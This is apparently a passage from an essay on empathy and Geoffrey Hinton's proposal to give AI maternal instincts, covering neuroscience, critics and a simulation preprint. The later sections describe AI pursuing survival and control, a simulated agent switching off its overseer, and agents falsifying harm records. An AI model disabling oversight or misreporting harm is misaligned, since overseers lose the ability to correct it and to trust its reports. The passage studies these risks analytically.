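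The girl can correct her mistake by taking account of whose hand it is. If each of her brother's accidents removed a tenth of the remaining error, her reaction would be weaker than −1 after 22 accidents, and the implied coupling weight would have fallen from 1 to below 0.1. The need for economy doesn't preserve her empathy, because she could keep a single concept of a burn and combine it with information about who has one, rather than learn every concept twice.

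Some reactions to other people's pain fade. In 2007 Yawei Cheng and colleagues showed videos of needles going into someone's skin to doctors who practised acupuncture and to people who did not. The doctors had much less activity in brain regions that respond to pain. They might have unlearned a false prediction, or they might have learned to control a reaction that got in the way of their work. Other reactions last, and most adults still wince when they see somebody punched in the stomach, even after a lifetime of seeing it in films.

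Artificial networks show some signs of the same fading. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, trained small networks on about six million positions from a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, can move, catch flies or give each other energy. Some units became more active when either character ran out of energy, much as mirror neurons respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same.

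This is weak evidence of empathy. The training data already specified when to help, and the game represented both characters' distress by the same number, so a shared response was easy to learn. In the network that Wyrick studied most closely, shared responses were the main input to a pathway that made Frog leap clear of rough ground, which serves Frog's own interests. One pathway for helping relied instead on units that distinguished Toad's distress from Frog's, and another combined both kinds of unit. The shared responses were strongest early in training and weakened as the network got better at the game, as we would expect from Byrnes's objection.

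Generalising from oneself can also produce the wrong motive. A boy who sees his sister enjoying chocolate may conclude that chocolate is good and want it for himself, without being pleased that she has it. If there is only one bar, they may fight because they both want it.

### Byrnes's case for dedicated social drives

Byrnes accepts that we may briefly represent another person's feeling with some of the brain activity involved in having it ourselves. He thinks our reaction then depends on innate circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Someone else's happiness makes an envious person miserable, and an enemy's pain can be enjoyable. If we only generalised from our own case, other people's pain would always feel bad and their pleasure good. Something else must be able to reverse the reaction, and Byrnes thinks it evolved by natural selection. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*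 (2022), he argues that an AI that learned as the brain does would lack our social instincts unless its designers built in drives like ours, and that researchers don't yet know in detail how ours work.

The work on mice supports him. Opposing groups of neurons in and around the hypothalamus help determine whether a male attacks a pup or cares for it, and the male's response changes within three weeks of mating. Generalisation from its own experience of cold or pain could not explain the change, because neither mating nor the passing of three weeks alters how cold and pain feel.

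Supporters of the generalisation hypothesis can accept much of this. They can treat the mistaken prediction as a starting point that evolution strengthened in animals and designers might strengthen in machines. But the designers would then have to build in a link, either by stopping the machine from learning that other people's injuries don't hurt it or by rewarding it for responding to them anyway. The machine would also need some state of its own that resembled a burned hand closely enough for the reaction to spread, and a program running in a data centre may not have one.

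## Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts

If designers have to build social drives into a machine, Geoffrey Hinton thinks they should start with maternal instincts. Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks. He left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. Since August 2025 he has argued that people will survive alongside much more intelligent machines only if those machines care about them as a mother cares about her baby.

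### Hinton's argument

Hinton first made the proposal at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. According to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, he expects any smart AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. Put together from several talks, his argument runs roughly as follows:

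1. AI much more intelligent than people could exist within 20 years, and people won't be able to keep it submissive.
2. Such AI will try to survive and gain control, so it may get rid of us unless it cares whether we live.
3. Mothers and babies are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.
4. Developers should therefore make AI care about people as a mother does, and more than it cares about itself.
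5. AI that cared in this way would not want to stop caring, even if it could.

In a 2026 talk in Toronto that BetaKit covered, Hinton said that only caring AIs would protect us from rogue ones, and called his proposal "the best I can do here, so far". He prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*).

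In October 2026, Hinton told The Telegraph that humanity would be "toast" unless machines cared about us. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he again contrasted a mother with an obedient assistant at the Starmus festival in Tenerife. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) adds that he wants machines' commitment to people to last even if they learn to modify their own programming, and notes that nobody has a reliable way to do this. In November, 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* described a Channel 4 News interview in which he said more generally that developers should train AI to behave well instead of pursuing its goals at any cost, and that companies spend too little on finding out how people could live safely with it.

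### Whether babies control their mothers

A crying baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides what it eats and where it sleeps, and if it crawls towards a fire she carries it away even if it screams. Babies influence their mothers mostly where their mothers already want to help. Natural selection has not made mothers give in on everything else, which is why mothers and babies come into conflict over weaning.

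Hinton has used the relationship between adult and child to illustrate how AI might control us, as well as how we might control it. Boran recalls that at a Las Vegas conference in 2025, Hinton warned that superintelligent AI could manage people as an adult manages a three-year-old, by offering the equivalent of sweets.

Hinton's proposal does not need his claim that babies control their mothers. A mother is far more intelligent than her infant and still wants it to live, because care depends on particular brain circuits and not on how clever the infant is. This makes a caring superintelligence conceivable, but a superintelligence that protected people could still overrule them.

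Babies are not alone in controlling people more capable than themselves. Ministers direct scientists who understand far more than they do, and patients can dismiss their doctors. Hinton could reasonably answer that pay, law and the threat of dismissal work only when neither side is vastly more capable. But people might depend on a superintelligent machine permanently, whereas parental care evolved to produce adults who no longer need it. Adults who look after a parent with dementia may therefore be a closer match than mothers, because the parent will never become independent again.

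### Caring about us more than about itself

Some animals do put their young first. In many octopus species, the female guards her eggs for weeks or months without eating and dies around the time they hatch. Selection could favour this because she breeds only once, so starving doesn't prevent her from having later offspring she would otherwise have had. A female mammal can usually breed again, and her care depends on her own condition and the infant's prospects. Some of the parents who left babies at Europe's foundling homes were protecting themselves or their other children. In the coupling models, Hinton's condition would mean a weight above 1, and an agent with that weight gives away food while hungry.

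A simple operation can end even the octopus's devotion to her eggs. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky reported that brooding females abandoned their eggs, began eating again and lived much longer after he removed their optic glands, a pair of small organs near the brain. Someone who gained access to a machine's program might likewise be able to make it stop caring.

Engineers can choose a higher weight than evolution did, so a machine wouldn't necessarily share the limits of mammalian care. But those limits do show that Hinton needs something better than a copy of a real mother. Nursing mice, for example, attack strangers. Hinton relies on a similar protectiveness when he expects caring AIs to defend us, but an AI that regarded one country's citizens as its young might treat everyone else as intruders. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*,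 he expects countries to cooperate because they all want AI that supports people rather than replacing them. But they could still disagree about which people it should support.

A further difficulty is that the cues that prompt care can mislead. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, observed in reply to Hinton that parental instincts also lead people and many other animals to protect helpless or cute creatures of other species. This helps Hinton's case, since people would be another species to a machine. But a machine that responded to signs of helplessness might give more help to a chatbot programmed to plead than to a person suffering quietly, much as reed warblers go on feeding a cuckoo chick.

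### Whether a caring machine would keep caring

There is a good argument for Hinton's claim that most caring machines would not want to lose their maternal instinct. Omohundro pointed out in 2008 that a system usually has reason to preserve its goals, because it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die.

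Whether Hinton's claim holds for a machine depends on how the machine evaluates changes to itself. If the fed possessor with a hungry partner only wanted its drive to be low, it would do best to set its coupling weight to 0. But suppose it judges every plan by its present weight of 0.5. After setting the weight to 0, it would eat the food itself and leave the partner hungry. By its present weight, that outcome gives a drive of 1.55, while passing the food gives 0.37, so it should pass the food and keep the weight as it is. The claim is therefore plausible for a machine that wants people to be well, but not for one that wants relief from its distress about them.

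Biology offers little evidence about whether machines that could rewrite their own motives would keep their care, because no animal can rewrite its own. People sometimes wish they could. A man whose wife has left him might gladly take a pill to stop loving her, though few parents would take one to stop loving a child who needed them. Hinton also says only that "most" machines would keep their care. If 1% of a thousand independent systems gave it up, the other 990 would have to restrain those ten.

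The argument covers only changes that a machine chooses knowingly. A mouse does not decide to stop caring when her pups grow up. A machine that kept learning might also lose its care without choosing to, gradually and as a side effect of getting better at something else.

### Objections about bodies and instincts

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. This may well be a reason to doubt that a machine could feel what a mother feels, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that one could reliably act for someone's good. Voles without a working oxytocin receptor still raise their young, and Yoshida and Man's agents kept their partners alive without any chemistry.

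Boran, who reports Thagard's view, adds that a simulation of caring doesn't guarantee good behaviour when incentives change. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes researchers who agree with Thagard but think the missing biochemistry is only part of the problem, because simulated emotions are strategic. The objection about strategy is more serious than the one about biochemistry. A salesman may ask about your children every month and forget them once you stop buying. Companies train chatbots partly on people's approval, so a chatbot can learn to sound caring whether or not anything in it is directed at the user's welfare. To find out whether anything is, researchers would have to see what the chatbot did when helping someone won it no approval.

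Boran mainly objects that the proposal is sexist, since it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, questions whether a maternal instinct exists at all. Many women do not bond with their babies at once, and research suggests the bond often develops through experience. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who thinks men largely constructed the idea that women's biology makes them selfless.

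The mouse experiments partly support these critics, because both sexes share the basic circuit and can become more caring with experience. But pregnancy hormones matter too, so maternal instinct is not entirely a myth, at least in mice. Hinton could speak of "parental" instincts instead without weakening his argument.

Harrison Dupré also notes that Hinton mentioned the social pressure on mothers to look after their babies. That pressure would be harder to reproduce in a machine. A mother cares what her neighbours think partly because she may need them, and a machine far more capable than everyone else might not need anyone.

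### A life of being looked after

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and a longtime friend of Hinton's, publicly disagreed with his framing. Boran reports that she called instead for "human-centred AI" that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection would apply even if Hinton's plan worked perfectly, because people cared for like babies would make very few decisions about their own lives.

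In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a related danger, which he called "human enfeeblement". If machines did more and more of our work, people would forget how to maintain their civilisation and become like passengers on a cruise ship. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks people could also lose the capacity to care. He treats care as a set of skills that need practice, such as noticing what matters, putting a vague concern into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and making and keeping promises. For example, someone whose AI drafted all her apologies would get less practice at working out what she was sorry for.

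Rousse offers no measurements, and people have handed over a lot of work to machines without obviously caring less. But an artificial mother might cause this harm through its care. Christian's *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025) considers machines as our caregivers. Rousse builds on it and reads it as suggesting that a distorted form of care could spoil us. A good carer sometimes refuses people what they want, for their own good. The psychologist Alison Gopnik likewise describes good caregiving as supporting another person's growing independence.

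Homeostatic coupling by itself would tend to produce the spoiling kind of care. Suppose a girl learning to ride a bicycle falls off, cries and gets back on. An agent rewarded for reducing her distress might never let go of the saddle, or might take the bicycle away. To let her fall, it would have to value something else as well, such as whether she can ride next month.

A machine that put our good above our wishes would need its own view of what is good for us, and if we couldn't fire it, we would have to live with its mistakes. On one of his slides in Toronto, Hinton hoped that AI would want people to "realize their full but rather limited potential", so he isn't asking for a machine that spoils us. But a mother helps her child do this partly by handing over control as the child grows up, and in Hinton's picture people always remain children.

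### Guardrails and governance

LeCun described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". LeCun would hardwire AI systems to act only to achieve specified goals, within built-in guardrails. These would include broad ones, such as empathy and subservience to humans, and simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Such specific rules are much easier to test than love, but someone has to think of them in advance. LeCun also wants AI to be subservient, but Hinton thinks subservience will fail once machines are more intelligent than we are.

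Boran would rather have governance and accountability than any kind of artificial parent, because a few privileged people in a few companies decide what these systems are like. Laws could make companies test their machines or answer for the harm the machines do. Such laws are compatible with building in care, but they don't solve the problem that worries Hinton most, which is how to survive a machine that no company or government can control.

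### Balogh's artificial upbringing

When asked in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, Hinton answered, "Not really." A year later, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) presented a mathematical version of part of the proposal. This single-author preprint, by Csaba Balogh of Semmelweis University in Hungary, concerns a very small simulated world.

Balogh argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In his simulation, a "mother" network evaluates the actions of a "child" network only while the child is being trained. The child lives among a few people who sometimes ask for water, and it has two steps to serve each request. It can also spend a step on its own task, which earns it a reward. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and replacing it takes a step.

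Balogh's first theorem concerns a learner whose objective and inputs do not depend on what counts as harm to the recipient. Swapping the labels "harmed" and "unharmed" would not change what the learner does, because nothing it learns from contains them. Such a learner therefore can't learn to care, although it might help by chance or because helping serves its objective. In one simulation, a child guided only by its own reward let requests lapse at a rate of 0.354 per step. The theorem is close to a truism, and Balogh says it does not rule out care arising from richer training. It also does not show that what a language model has read about care is useless.

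He supplies the missing link in three parts. The first is a fixed vocabulary of harm, which scores an outcome 1 if nobody is harmed, 0.2 if a request lapses and 0 if someone receives poisoned water. The second is a learned measure of acceptability, which rates each action by the best outcome the child could still guarantee after taking it. The third is a veto, which blocks any action rated below one half. If every action is rated below one half, the veto blocks all but the highest-rated one. The child's own reward affects only the choice among the remaining actions.

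Suppose someone is thirsty, the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the child spends the first step on its own task, nobody is harmed yet, but on the last step it can only serve the poisoned water or let the request lapse. Doing its own task therefore scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1 because the child can still serve clean water on the last step, so the veto allows only the replacement.

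Balogh uses a veto because a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. The child gets a reward of 3 in thanks for serving water. If the penalty for harm were 100, it would prefer to cause harm once the reward for its own task exceeded 103. A coupling weight has the same weakness if the machine's own reward can grow without limit. A homeostatic machine might be safer in this respect because it gains nothing from charging once its battery is full. Balogh proves that a large enough penalty does work when the values the agent puts on its own actions are bounded.

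He also tested whether care could survive further learning. In a second small world, the child had to reply to people without saying a harmful word. Balogh then trained the networks on another task while deliberately making their internal representations of harmful and harmless replies more similar. After each proposed learning step, a safeguard checked whether the network could still make every required judgement by a fixed margin. If it couldn't, the safeguard shortened or rejected the step. In one run, it rejected 72 of 120 steps.

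With the safeguard, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. In the 270 of those episodes set in the speech world, they always replied without using the harmful word. Without the safeguard, one of the three networks would have allowed harmful replies, and the other two sometimes vetoed every action.

The perfect score mainly confirms that the safeguard worked as proved, since exact models of both worlds had supplied all the correct judgements before the test. The 486 episodes also covered only 162 starting positions, each run with three networks. In a preregistered test, the child's measure instead learned from the immediate consequences of actions, and the test did not pass overall. Two of its criteria were badly chosen, but one of the five runs also caused harm that the child could have avoided.

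The work also does not establish Hinton's claim that a caring machine would want to keep caring. Balogh says he has "no general result showing whether the child would choose to keep this mechanism". His proofs assume that nothing tampers with the veto or the safeguard. When he gave the child a way to switch off its mother during training, the child preferred to do so unless the reward from thanks was at least 82% of the reward from its own task.

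The construction resembles LeCun's guardrails more than a mother's motive. The child pursues its own reward and can't take certain actions, so it is doubtful that it cares about others.

### Choices for the designer

A designer could not learn from how care evolved whose welfare a machine should care about. Balogh's child treats everyone in the same role alike, so its judgements also apply to newcomers, and he checked this in worlds with up to 128 people. But only one person asks for water at a time. When he allowed two requests at once, the old judgements permitted actions that would leave somebody thirsty. If an action affects several people, the child judges it by its effect on whoever fares worst, so letting one person down counts as much as letting down a hundred. A coupled drive would normally add up everyone's distress instead, and we can't learn from mother rats which method is right.

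The phrase "more than itself" also leaves the strength of the link unclear. Suppose a machine gives each person's distress a weight of 0.001 relative to its own. The distress of a million people would then count a thousand times as much as equal distress in the machine, so in one sense it cares about us more than itself. But it might let one person die to avoid a minor inconvenience. With a weight of 2 for each person, it would put anyone's need ahead of an equal need of its own, but might still sacrifice one person to save two.

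Designers must also decide how the machine detects need. Balogh compared two simulated children that could falsify the record of what happened to a person. The one that had learned from reports falsified them at almost every step, and actual harm rose to 22 times the unavoidable level while reported harm was zero. The other had learned from the person's real state and did not falsify the record when someone needed help. Outside a simulation, nobody can give a machine direct access to a person's real state.

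Then somebody has to protect the link from later training. Balogh added a false signal, which always indicated that everything was fine, to what the measure learned from. When the false signal made up less than 37.5% of the total, the child's decisions stayed within the safe set. At 40%, the guarantee failed after 27 updates. In the runs where it failed, harmful choices became noticeable only 129 to 535 steps later, so anyone watching only the child's behaviour would have discovered the failure late.

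Companies also train new models on the output of older ones. Balogh cites experiments by Alex Cloud and colleagues in which one language model acquired another's traits by training on its output, even when that output was only strings of numbers. This happened only when the two models shared a base model or were closely matched. An older machine might pass care on to a newer one in the same way, but it might also pass on a fault in that care, and inspecting the training data might not reveal the fault.
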